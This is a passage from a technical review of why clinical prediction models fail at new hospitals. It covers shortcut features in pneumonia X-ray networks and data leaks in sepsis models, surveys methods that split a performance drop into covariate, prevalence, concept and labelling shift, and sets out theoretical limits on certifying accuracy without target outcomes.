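| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly lower on outside images in three of five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-source networks tested on images from Indiana, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop.

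The NIH network's AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The large difference in pneumonia prevalence between the two sites doesn't explain this drop, because prevalence shift leaves the AUROC unchanged. Mount Sinai's patients were also on average 16 years older than those at the NIH, and most of their images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

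The outcome labels differed too. The researchers counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. They trained a program to read the reports. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the program found 34 of 41 positive reports and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 others. Correcting for those error rates with the confusion-matrix formula still gives a prevalence of 34%, so the program's errors do not seem to explain the high prevalence. The looser standard may explain part of the difference, and applying a single standard to the reports from all three sources would show how much.

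### How prevalence shift turns into concept shift

The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two sources separately. The higher combined AUROC came from pairs in which the case and the non-case were from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia in the two datasets and only 20% of those without. Treating every Mount Sinai image as positive would therefore detect pneumonia with a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 80% and an AUROC of about 0.86. When the researchers ranked the test images by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

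A network can do this only if the source can be identified from the image. In a separate experiment, a network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source.

Suppose that an image contains both the lung findings z and marks that identify the hospital s, and that the findings look the same everywhere in patients with pneumonia and in those without it. A network trained on both sources then learns

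odds of pneumonia = [P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0)] × prevalence odds at hospital s

The odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, so the predicted odds for identical lungs are about 43 times as high if the image carries Mount Sinai's marks rather than the NIH's. For a finding that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, the predicted risk is 72% with Mount Sinai's marks and 6% with the NIH's.

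At a hypothetical new hospital with Mount Sinai's equipment but a prevalence of 1%, the true risk for a patient with this finding is 5%, but the network predicts 72%. The same image has a different risk than in the training data, so P(Y|X) has changed. P(X|Y) has changed too, because 91% of the pneumonia images in the training data had Mount Sinai's marks and all of those at the new hospital do. Correcting for the drop in prevalence, from 10% in the combined training data to 1%, lowers the prediction only to 19%. If the images had contained only lung findings, this would have been a prevalence shift and the same correction would have given exactly 5%, but the extra information in the marks makes it a concept shift.

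Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by choosing images so that 5% showed pneumonia overall, while its frequency at each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

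The more the training hospitals differed, the better the network did on images from those hospitals. There is good evidence that this gain disappeared in Indiana, but weaker evidence that performance there got worse, because each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about 0.09. In the main experiment, the score of the network trained on both sources dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. It still did at least as well there as within either training hospital, so most of the drop was the loss of an advantage that no single hospital could have used.

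Importance weighting would not help, because the development and validation images barely overlap. When a classifier can almost always identify which hospital an image came from, nearly every development image gets a weight close to zero.

### Shortcut features

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature, such as the metal token, that predicts the outcome through some process other than the disease. Shortcuts can exist within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error. If the hospital swapped the scanners, a model that relied on this difference would perform worse even if the patients stayed the same.

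External validation does not always reveal a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lung in the NIH data also show a tube. A model that detects tubes might do well at any hospital, since all hospitals use them, but it would miss untreated patients arriving at the emergency department.

Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating. Radiologists also want to know who ordered an image and why, and removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could severely damage a model's performance. This defence of shortcuts is fair at a hospital where the pattern holds and staff would notice if it changed, but weaker for a model sold to hundreds of hospitals.

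### Failures without a shift

Lasko and colleagues think a noticeable share of reported failures at new sites are due to unrecognised overfitting, which internal validation can expose. The X-ray networks had lower AUROCs on outside images than on held-out images from their own source, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

A leak is information in the development data that would not be available when doctors use the model. Suppose 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients receive antibiotics during their stay. A model that uses only whether a patient received antibiotics has an AUROC of 0.90 on complete records. Before doctors suspect an infection, nobody has received antibiotics, so every patient gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

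A leak of this kind probably explains much of the original Epic model's drop in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47 at Michigan. When Kamran and colleagues separated treatments from tests, the AUROC was 0.55 on scores from before any order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 on scores from before any order for blood cultures or lactate. The second figure may be lower because test orders reveal more of what doctors suspect, but test orders also tend to come earlier, when the model has less data.

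*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* lists three reasons why sepsis models disappoint in practice. Incorporation bias occurs when a predictor is also part of the outcome's definition. Diagnostic suspicion bias occurs when the existence of a test result reflects what a doctor already suspects. Only the third, population drift, requires a change in the patients. If a model ranked patients using information leaked through either of the first two, recalibration cannot restore that ranking, so developers have to remove the leaked information and test the model again.

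Leaks can also occur between training and test data. The developers of CheXNet, an X-ray model, at first divided their data by image instead of by patient, so the test set could include patients whose other X-rays were in the training set. A leak and a shift can affect the same model. Zech and colleagues kept each patient's images together when they reproduced CheXNet for their NIH network, but the network still did worse at Mount Sinai.

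A model can also fail because people use it to answer a different question from the one it was trained to answer. With the 1997 pneumonia model, doctors needed P(death | x, sent home) but got P(death | x, usual hospital care). Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 20% risk at home. A prediction of 5% is perfectly calibrated at any hospital with the same patients and care, but it is 15 points too low for deciding whether to send them home. Validation on hospital patients cannot reveal the error, because none of them went home.

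A 2015 study found the asthma pattern with a model whose weights people can read, and proposed correcting the weight by hand. Lasko and colleagues argue that this does not address the cause. Manual correction fixes only the patterns that look wrong to a doctor, and other patients may also have a low recorded risk because of their treatment. A sound answer requires data on similar patients treated at home, or explicit assumptions about how they would fare there.

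### An order of questions

It makes sense to check how the evaluation was done before looking for differences between the patients, because comparing risks at two hospitals is of little use if they measured different things. A failure can have several causes, so it also makes sense to keep looking after finding one.

1. Did the model do well on held-out patients from the development setting, with all of each patient's records on the same side of the split? If not, it may be overfitted.
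2. Was every input available when doctors needed the prediction, and did both evaluations choose scores in the same way? If not, recalculate performance before comparing hospitals.
3. Does the model predict the quantity on which the decision depends? A risk under usual care is no guide to withholding that care.
4. Do the features and the outcome mean the same thing in both places? Laboratories may use different codes or units for the same test, which is a data error to correct. If relabelling the outcomes by one rule removes the drop in performance, the cause was labelling shift.
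5. Can a classifier tell which hospital a record came from? If it is nearly always right, overlap is poor and the model may be using shortcuts.
6. Do patients with the same features have the same risk in both places? If so, any remaining difference is covariate shift.
7. If their risk differs, have the odds changed by the same factor for every kind of patient? If so, prevalence shift is likely, although a treatment that helps everyone equally can look almost the same. If the factor varies, the cause is concept shift, and the hospital should look for new treatments, changes in testing, unrecorded risk factors and effects of the model's own alerts.

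## Methods that split a performance drop by type of shift

When several types of shift occur at once, a hospital needs to know how much each one contributed to the drop in performance. If most of the drop comes from a different patient mix, for example, collecting thousands of new outcomes to refit the model may be a poor use of money. Several methods published since 2023 estimate each contribution. Most need individual patient records, including outcomes, from both the development and target settings.

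The fever model can illustrate how these methods work. If staff treat every fever as sepsis, they are wrong about 70% of patients with a fever and 5% of the rest, which is 18% of all patients at the development hospital. Suppose that 80% of patients at a new hospital have a fever and that 10% of these have sepsis. The risk without a fever is still 5%. Staff are now wrong about 73% of patients, an increase of 55 percentage points. Both the share of patients with a fever and the risk of sepsis among them have changed.

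### Patients common to both settings

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method called DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". An analyst can compare P(Y|X) only for kinds of patients that occur in both settings, so DISDE constructs a shared group S of such patients. Let R_dev(x) and R_target(x) be the model's average loss for patients with features x in the development and target settings, respectively. The total change in loss is the sum of three terms, where E_S means the average over S.

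| Source of the change | Term | Fever example |
|---|---|---|
| More patients who are hard to classify but familiar | E_S[R_dev] − E_dev[R_dev] | 37.5% − 18% = 19.5 points |
| Changed risks for given features | E_S[R_target] − E_S[R_dev] | 47.5% − 37.5% = 10 points |
| Patients rare or unseen in development | E_target[R_target] − E_S[R_target] | 73% − 47.5% = 25.5 points |

To construct the shared group, the analyst trains a classifier on equal numbers of patients from both settings to predict each patient's setting from the features. The analyst then weights each development patient by the predicted probability that they came from the target setting, and each target patient by the predicted probability that they came from the development setting. In the example, development patients with a fever get a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.2. These weights are reversed at the new hospital. After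 weighting, half of the patients at each hospital have a fever, so any remaining difference in loss must come from changed risks.

These weights never exceed 1, which avoids the extreme values that make ordinary importance weights unstable. But if the two settings barely overlap, nearly every weight is close to zero, and the comparison depends on a few patients who may not be typical of either hospital. Precision also depends on the number of outcomes. With 1,000 development patients and 250 target patients, the 10 points attributed to changed risks would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

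Attributing 25.5 points to rare or unseen patients seems odd, because a fifth of the development patients had a fever. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two patient-mix terms can be arbitrary, and they suggest treating the terms as similar in practice. The two terms together account for 45 of the 55 points.

The DISDE paper cites the Epic sepsis model as a reason for developing such a method, but its experiments use census data and satellite images. In one, a model predicted whether people in West Virginia had a job, using data that excluded their education. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a changed P(Y|X), as it should when a relevant feature is missing. When the researchers added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data,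 its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

In another experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and DISDE attributed most of the loss to people rare or unseen in training. When the training data contained all ages but too many young people, DISDE attributed more of the loss to people of kinds common in training. Reweighting the training data then raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

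### Dividing the drop over a causal graph

DISDE treats all the features as one block. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop more finely, but the analyst must first supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. The graph splits the joint distribution into one part per variable, P(variable | its direct causes). For an intensive care model, the parts might include the distribution of age, the distribution of vital signs given age, and the risk of death given everything else.

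The method then uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The analyst switches the parts from their development form to their target form one at a time and records the change in loss at each step. The change from switching a part depends on the order, so the part's contribution is its average change over all possible orders.

The fever example has only two parts, P(X) and P(Y|X). If the patient mix changes first, the error rate rises from 18% to 57%, and the changed risks then raise it to 73%. If the risks change first, the error rate rises only from 18% to 22%, because few patients have a fever yet, and the patient mix then adds the other 51 points. Averaged over the two orders, P(X) accounts for 45 points and P(Y|X) for 10. DISDE gives the same split because the share of fever patients in its shared group is exactly halfway between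 those of the two hospitals.

Nobody can observe a hospital where only some of the parts have changed, so Zhang and colleagues estimate its loss by weighting the development patients. Each patient's weight is the product of one ratio for every changed part v:

w = Π P_target(v | causes of v) / P_dev(v | causes of v)

The ratios come from classifiers trained to tell the two settings apart. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so larger graphs require approximations. The contributions always add up to the total change. A part contributes zero if it did not change or if its change has no effect on the loss. A part that improved performance has a contribution with the opposite sign from those that reduced it.

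Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, using four hospitals in the American Midwest for development and four in the South as the target. They expected only a small drop in performance, so they created a larger one by removing many older patients from the Midwestern data. They also used only 250 patients from the South, to mimic the small sample a hospital might have soon after adopting a model. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 (29.5%) of this increase to the age distribution.

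The researchers then added older Midwestern patients and refitted the model, which reduced the drop by 36.6%, roughly as the attribution to age would suggest, though the refitted model also had more data. The refitted model did better than one refitted to the Southern patients alone or to both groups merged. The test shows that the method can detect an age shift the researchers introduced, but nobody knows the correct split for the rest of the drop.

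### Tumour images and the direction of the arrow

The same paper analyses Camelyon17, a dataset of pathology images from five hospitals, where the task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour tissue. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on each hospital's images and tested it on images from the other four. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in P(X), the appearance of the images, and little to changes in P(Y|X). Earlier work supports this explanation, because adapting a model using only unlabelled images from the new hospital improves its performance on this dataset.

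But this finding depends on the assumed graph. Zhang and colleagues draw the arrow from image to label because pathologists label the images by looking at them. The arrow could also point from disease to image, since the disease causes what the image shows. The method would then split the performance drop between changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y). If tumours were equally common in all five sets of images, the method would attribute the whole drop to a change in P(X|Y) rather than to covariate shift.

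Drawing the arrow in the wrong direction can make a pure prevalence shift look mostly like covariate shift. Suppose that sepsis rises from 10% to 25% of patients, while fever stays as common as before both in patients with sepsis and in those without it. The error rate from treating every fever as sepsis then rises from 18% to 21.7%. With an arrow from sepsis to fever, the method correctly attributes all 3.7 points to P(Y). With an arrow from fever to sepsis, it attributes about 3.2 points to P(X) and 0.5 to P(Y|X). An analyst who relied on the second result might reweight by features, which does not correct for a change in prevalence.

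In this example the mistake would show in the outcomes, because sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals. When several parts have changed, the mistake may not show in this way. Zhang and colleagues point out that data alone cannot generally establish the direction of cause and effect, so someone with medical knowledge has to draw the graph.

The method also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of image at the new hospital occurs at the original one. This may not hold for Camelyon17. In the 2018 pneumonia study, a neural network could identify the source of almost any X-ray. If Camelyon17's pathology images are as easy to tell apart by source, there are few comparable images from which to judge whether P(Y|X) changed.

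### Down to single variables

Drawing a full graph for dozens of diagnosis codes is rarely practical. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) only divides the features into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and the remaining variables Z, such as diagnoses. The method first splits the drop into three parts by changing P(W), P(Z|W) and P(Y|W,Z), in that order. Because the order is fixed, the fever example gets a different split than before.

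| Way of splitting the 55 points | Patient mix | Changed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix first, as in Feng and colleagues | 39 | 16 |
| Risks first | 51 | 4 |
| Average of both orders, as in Zhang and colleagues | 45 | 10 |
| Shared group, as in Cai and colleagues | 45 | 10 |

None of these answers is wrong. The changed risks lower performance more where more patients have a fever, and the methods divide this joint effect differently. Two papers may report different shares for covariate shift partly because they used different methods.

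At its second level, the method scores single variables by how well each one explains which patients were affected. Let Δ(x) be the change in loss for patients with features x, and Δ_s(x) the change that would have occurred if only the variables in a set s had shifted. For the changed risks, the score of the set is

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s(x) − Δ(x))²] / E[Δ(x)²]

The score is 1 if those variables explain the whole pattern. For the changed diagnoses, the formula compares groups of patients with the same baseline variables instead. Shapley values then divide this score among the individual variables.

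To calculate Δ_s without a causal graph, the method has to assume what a shift in one variable would look like. For a shift in features, it assumes that the chosen variable changed and that the other variables depend on it as before. For a shift in risks, it assumes that the new risk depends only on the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen variable. A poor assumption should produce a low score. In one simulation, a change in one variable caused a second variable to change, and of the four methods compared, only this one ranked the first variable above the second.

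The clinical test used a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Researchers fitted it to general patients at a large safety-net hospital, which treats many poor or uninsured people, and then applied it to heart failure patients at the same hospital. Each group had 3,750 records. Accuracy fell from 70% in the general patients to 53% in the heart failure patients, and the method attributed the drop mainly to covariate shift.

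Comparing averages did not help find the cause, because nearly every feature differed significantly between the two groups. The detailed scores pointed mostly to two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis mattered more.

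Feng and colleagues describe retraining on reweighted data as the usual response when covariate shift explains most of a drop, but this may not restore much accuracy here. If many heart failure patients have a risk of readmission near 50%, no model with the same 20 features could classify them well, even if every predicted risk were correct. Comparing predicted and observed risks in these patients would show whether the model's predictions were wrong or the patients were harder to classify.

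When Feng and colleagues moved a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. With the same method, they attributed this drop mainly to a change in P(Y|X) rather than to a change in the mix of people, with income as the most important variable.

### Badly affected subgroups

An average can hide a serious failure in one group of patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a set of tests called SHIFT to look for such groups. The analyst decides in advance how small a group is worth considering and how large a loss of performance is acceptable. For any group A, the change in loss splits into two parts:

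change in A = (E_target[R_dev | A] − E_dev[R_dev | A]) + E_target[R_target − R_dev | A]

The part in parentheses is the effect of a different patient mix within the group, and the rest is the effect of changed risks. The researchers use half of the records to find the group that seems worst affected and the other half to test whether its loss exceeds the limit. Without this split, the search would usually find a group that did badly only by chance. They repeat the procedure for each type of shift because the patients harmed by a changed mix may not be those harmed by changed risks.

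If a test finds such a group, a second round of testing looks for a cause. It checks whether a shift in each variable alone could explain the performance drop, and flags every variable it cannot rule out. With few patients, it can rule out very little, so a variable may be flagged only because there is too little data about it. The search for groups can also miss real performance drops. In simulations with 8,000 records per setting, it detected a change in risks confined to one subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 94% for a change in patient mix.

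Singh and colleagues applied the tests to a readmission model transferred from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. They had 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, with 27 features. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital. If the subgroup was about as common at the original hospital, it accounts for roughly the whole average drop (0.418 × 15.4 = 6.4), and accuracy for the other patients fell little or not at all.

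The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both the changed mix and the changed risks. A variable that explains both may have changed in meaning, so the researchers checked how each hospital had extracted it and found that the two had done so differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer showed a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup.

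This is the most useful clinical result from any of these methods, because it led to a repair that needed no new model. It also shows that labelling the type of shift may not reveal its cause. The tests indicated that both P(X) and P(Y|X) had changed, but part of the problem was a data error that reweighting or refitting would only have covered up. The researchers used the statistics to decide where to look, and found the error by reading the extraction procedure.

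### Identifying a shift without outcomes

A hospital may have to wait weeks for biopsy results and years for survival data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify the type of shift from new images alone. They compare the new images with a reference set from the original setting in two ways. One comparison uses the disease model's predictions. The other uses a general summary of each image from a self-supervised network, which has learned to describe images without any disease labels. The procedure has four steps:

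1. Test whether the predictions or the image summaries differ between the two sets. If neither does, report no shift.
2. Estimate the new disease prevalence from the predictions, assuming that P(X|Y) is fixed, and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the image summaries again. If they no longer differ, report prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, compare the predictions again. If these differed at first but now match, report both shifts, and otherwise report covariate shift alone.

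The two comparisons detect different types of shift. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing predictions detected only 25% of changes in scanner, while nearly all the image summaries detected at least 80%. Predictions were better for detecting changes in prevalence. A model trained to find pneumonia is not trained to identify the scanner or the patient's sex, so a change in either may barely alter its output.

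Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 new images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of covariate shifts involving a change in scanner or source. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers created every shift by resampling existing datasets, and the procedure only had to choose among the types of shift they had simulated.

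The procedure cannot return concept shift or labelling shift as an answer. At the concept shift hospital described earlier, fever is as common as at the development hospital, so the predictions and features have the same distributions at both. The procedure would report no shift, although the AUROC has fallen from 0.72 to 0.57.

A covariate shift can also be misclassified as a prevalence shift. In the earlier example, where the share of patients with a fever rises from 20% to 30%, the estimated prevalence is 32.5%, which is wrong. Resampling the reference patients to that prevalence gives a group in which 30% have a fever, exactly as in the new patients, so the procedure would report a prevalence shift. An exact match is less likely with images, which contain far more information than a single yes-or-no feature, but the method still depends on the image summary capturing the difference.

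Reviewers for the 2025 MICCAI conference, which published the paper, raised similar doubts. One asked how changed predictions could show whether the prevalence had changed or the model worked badly on new images. Another noted that the researchers had not tested whether knowing the type of shift led to better corrections. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the wrong correction can do serious harm. That is a good reason to identify the type of shift, but it doesn't show that doing so improves corrections. The researchers also corrected their definition of prevalence shift, which now holds P(X|Y) fixed.

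### Shift measures and yearly performance

Another approach is to check whether changes in the data coincide with changes in performance. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They measured how much the distribution of diagnoses, procedures and patient characteristics differed between each pair of years, and used these differences to sort the years into two groups. Separately, they trained a model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, tested it on every other year, and grouped the years again by the models' performance.

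Grouping the years by patient data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and grouping them by the random forest models' sensitivity gave nearly the same split, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Both breaks fall around the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Models did better on years with the same coding system as their training data, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to make the systems comparable. The death rate was stable, so the researchers ruled out a prevalence shift and concluded that both covariate and concept shift had occurred.

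A statistical test of the match between the groupings gave P values of 0.02 to 0.03 for the random forests. These values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as independent, while neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. If each grouping had cut the period in two at a random point, the cuts would fall within one year of each other about 26% of the time. The match reflects one event, the change of codes, and that event's effect on performance is believable without the test. The dates in MIMIC-IV are accurate only to within a year, which may be why one break appears in 2014, before the switch.

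The study calls its approach unsupervised, meaning that it requires no outcomes. This is true of the measure for covariate shift, but the measures for concept shift compare patients who died with patients who survived, so a hospital could not calculate them until it knew the outcomes.

The same group has since released *dashi*, software for both kinds of analysis (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026). It measures the difference between two periods or hospitals with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. When the share of patients with a fever rises from 20% to 80%, the distance is 0.53. At the concept shift hospital, the distance between the feature distributions is 0.

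### What the hospitals did not record

Even with complete outcomes, the split depends on which variables the hospitals recorded. At the concept shift hospital, treating every fever as sepsis misclassifies 22% of patients, 4 percentage points more than at the development hospital. DISDE and the method of Feng and colleagues would attribute all 4 points to P(Y|X), and so would Shapley attribution with an arrow from fever to sepsis. The results would be the same for the hospital with a stricter outcome rule and the one without frail fever patients, because all three hospitals have identical tables. If the hospitals had recorded frailty as a feature, these methods would instead attribute the 4 points at the hospital without frail fever patients to P(X).

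Labelling shift is therefore included in the term for changed risks. Feng and colleagues list a different outcome definition, measurement error and missing variables among the possible reasons for a large term, but the method cannot distinguish between them. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines annotation shift as a change in the labels assigned to patients with the same underlying condition. Measuring this change directly requires information about the condition that is independent of the label, such as a second reading of the same images by one panel of experts.

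If the full records are available, an analyst can measure the effect of a new outcome rule before using any of these methods. Relabelling the development patients by the stricter rule raises the error rate at the development hospital from 18% to 22%. This matches the rate at the validation hospital, so the rule accounts for the whole 4-point gap. If a gap remains after relabelling, the analyst can split it with DISDE or Shapley attribution.

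These methods also do not apply directly to the AUROC, the measure that clinical validations report most often. They average each patient's loss, such as classification error or squared error, while the AUROC compares pairs of patients. A team that wants to explain a fall in AUROC has to analyze another measure instead, and covariate shift may account for a different share of the change in that measure than of the fall in AUROC.

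DISDE and Shapley attribution also usually require pooling patient records, because they train classifiers on patients from both settings. The four health systems that tested the Epic sepsis model shared no patient records, so they could not have used either method in its usual form.

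## What a certificate fitted on development data can and cannot cover

A certificate would be most useful before a hospital has any outcomes of its own. But a concept shift can leave the features unchanged, so the hospital's records look the same whether or not the model works there. A certificate can cover such a shift only if the analyst assumes a limit on the size of the shift, and the analyst cannot use the development data to check that limit.

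### Two hospitals with opposite outcomes

Suppose an analyst has unlimited development data and the features of every patient at the target hospital, but no outcomes from there. Imagine two versions of that hospital, A and B, with identical features. Every patient who has the disease in A is free of it in B, and the reverse. A yes-or-no prediction is right for each patient in exactly one version, so

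error in A + error in B = 1

and at least one of the two errors is 1/2 or more. The analyst has the same data in both versions and so calculates the same error bound. A bound that is valid in both must therefore be at least 1/2. If the bound may fail 5% of the time in each version, it must still be at least 1/2 at least 90% of the time.

More data or a better model would not help. With a cut-off of 0.5, the fever model never predicts sepsis, because its highest predicted risk is 30%. Its error at the development hospital is 10%. If version A is like the development hospital, the error is 10% in A and 90% in B, so a bound valid in both must be at least 90%. Flipping a coin for each patient is the only way to lower that bound to 50%.

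A prediction set can avoid error by containing both outcomes, but it is then of little use. A set with a single outcome is wrong in exactly one of the two versions. Since 90% coverage allows errors for at most 10% of patients in each version, at most 20% of patients can get a single-outcome set, and the other 80% must get "sepsis or no sepsis". *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for sets that must be reliable within each outcome group. Two target settings can produce the same observable data but need different cut-offs, and any method that achieves the required coverage in both without using target outcomes gives needlessly large sets in one of them.

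The argument applies to any two settings that differ only in their outcomes, not just to a complete swap of the ill and the healthy, which nobody expects to find. The development hospital and the concept shift hospital have the same share of fever patients, but treating every fever as sepsis is wrong for 18% of patients at the first and 22% at the second. An analyst who cannot rule out either setting needs an error bound of at least 22%.

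### Covariate shift as the only assumption

If overlap holds, at most one of versions A and B can have the same P(Y|X) as the development data, so assuming covariate shift excludes at least one of them. Without overlap, this assumption is much weaker than it seems. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner who has development data with outcomes and target data without them. It proves that, for samples of any size, every learning method has some target setting where its error is at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/2, even if covariate shift holds and the two feature distributions are close by a standard measure.

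A medical version of their construction uses age in years as the only feature. Suppose that every development patient has an odd age and every target patient has an even one, and that the share of patients in any age range is almost the same at both hospitals. No development patient has sepsis. Since no age occurs at both hospitals, the target P(Y|X) cannot contradict the development data at any age, so covariate shift holds whether all the target patients have sepsis or none do. Covariate shift alone does not imply that the risk at 64 is close to the risk at 63 and 65, though a doctor would assume it.

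Assuming overlap rules out this example, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the missing points a very small share of the development data would restore overlap without changing the results. Some weights would then be enormous. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample size needed grows without limit as the number of possible feature values grows. With hundreds of features in a hospital record, almost every patient has a unique combination of values.

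According to Ben-David and colleagues, a guarantee is possible if the feature distributions are close and some classifier of the chosen type has a low error in both settings. A hospital can check the first condition using its patients' features, but it needs outcomes to check the second. Ben-David and colleagues also describe two problems that a learner cannot distinguish from the available data. Weighting the development data cuts the error from almost 100% to almost zero in one problem and raises it from almost zero to almost 100% in the other.

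*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how rarely a careful method may be able to issue a certificate. The method must answer at least a given share of cases and keep the error among its answers below a limit; otherwise it refuses to certify. In 1,024 simulated settings with covariate shift, it certified 583 with exact weights and 8 with estimated weights, and none of these certificates was wrong. A baseline that used robust optimisation certified none. With estimated weights, the method also assumes that the analyst has specified in advance which groups may change in size.

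Allowing a method to reject new data does not solve the problem of unknown outcomes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) considers methods that first test for a shift and may then reject the data. For outcomes with no upper limit, such as the cost of a hospital stay, a few extreme target values can cause a large error that nothing in the training data indicates. Without assumptions about the target outcomes, the method cannot avoid accepting some such cases.

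*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be calculated without target outcomes if and only if the analyst's assumptions, the development data and the target features together leave only one possible target P(Y|X). Assuming covariate shift with overlap meets this condition, and so does assuming prevalence shift, but the two assumptions can give different accuracies.

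In the earlier example where the share of patients with a fever rises from 20% to 30%, the frequency of sepsis is 12.5% under covariate shift and 32.5% under prevalence shift. With a cut-off of 0.5, the fever model's error equals this frequency. The data are the same under both shifts, so no method can be right in both cases.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method for estimating a model's accuracy on target patients. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of development patients above it matches the model's accuracy on them, then uses the share of target patients above the same threshold as the estimate. On image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. At the concept shift hospital, the features have not changed, so the method would return the development error of 10%, even if every outcome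 were reversed and the true error were 90%.

### Robust optimisation

The best reply to the reversal argument is to exclude such extreme cases. Distributionally robust optimisation does this by calculating the worst error over all distributions within a chosen distance of the development data. It needs no assumption about the type of shift, so it can cover a concept shift that is small enough.

A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

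KL = Σ P_target(x, y) log[P_target(x, y) / P_dev(x, y)]

It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Let e be the error rate in the development data and ρ the largest distance allowed, called the radius. The worst error rate is then the largest z for which

z log(z / e) + (1 − z) log[(1 − z) / (1 − e)] ≤ ρ

The worst distribution contains more of the patients the model gets wrong and fewer of the others. The table applies this to the rule of treating every fever as sepsis. The last column sets the radius at each hospital's actual distance and ignores sampling error.

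| Hospital | KL distance | AUROC | Error with a 0.5 cut-off | Error if every fever counts as sepsis | Worst error within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0 | 0.72 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Covariate shift | 0.83 | 0.61 | 25% | 57% | 77% |
| Prevalence shift | 0.05 | 0.72 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| Concept shift | 0.02 | 0.57 | 6% | 22% | 27% |

A certificate fitted on development data can cover a concept shift if its radius is large enough to include the shift. The smallest such radius here gives a bound of 27%, above the actual error of 22%, whereas weighting by features would have predicted no change. The hospital with reversed outcomes has a distance of 2.19, far outside this radius, so this certificate does not cover it.

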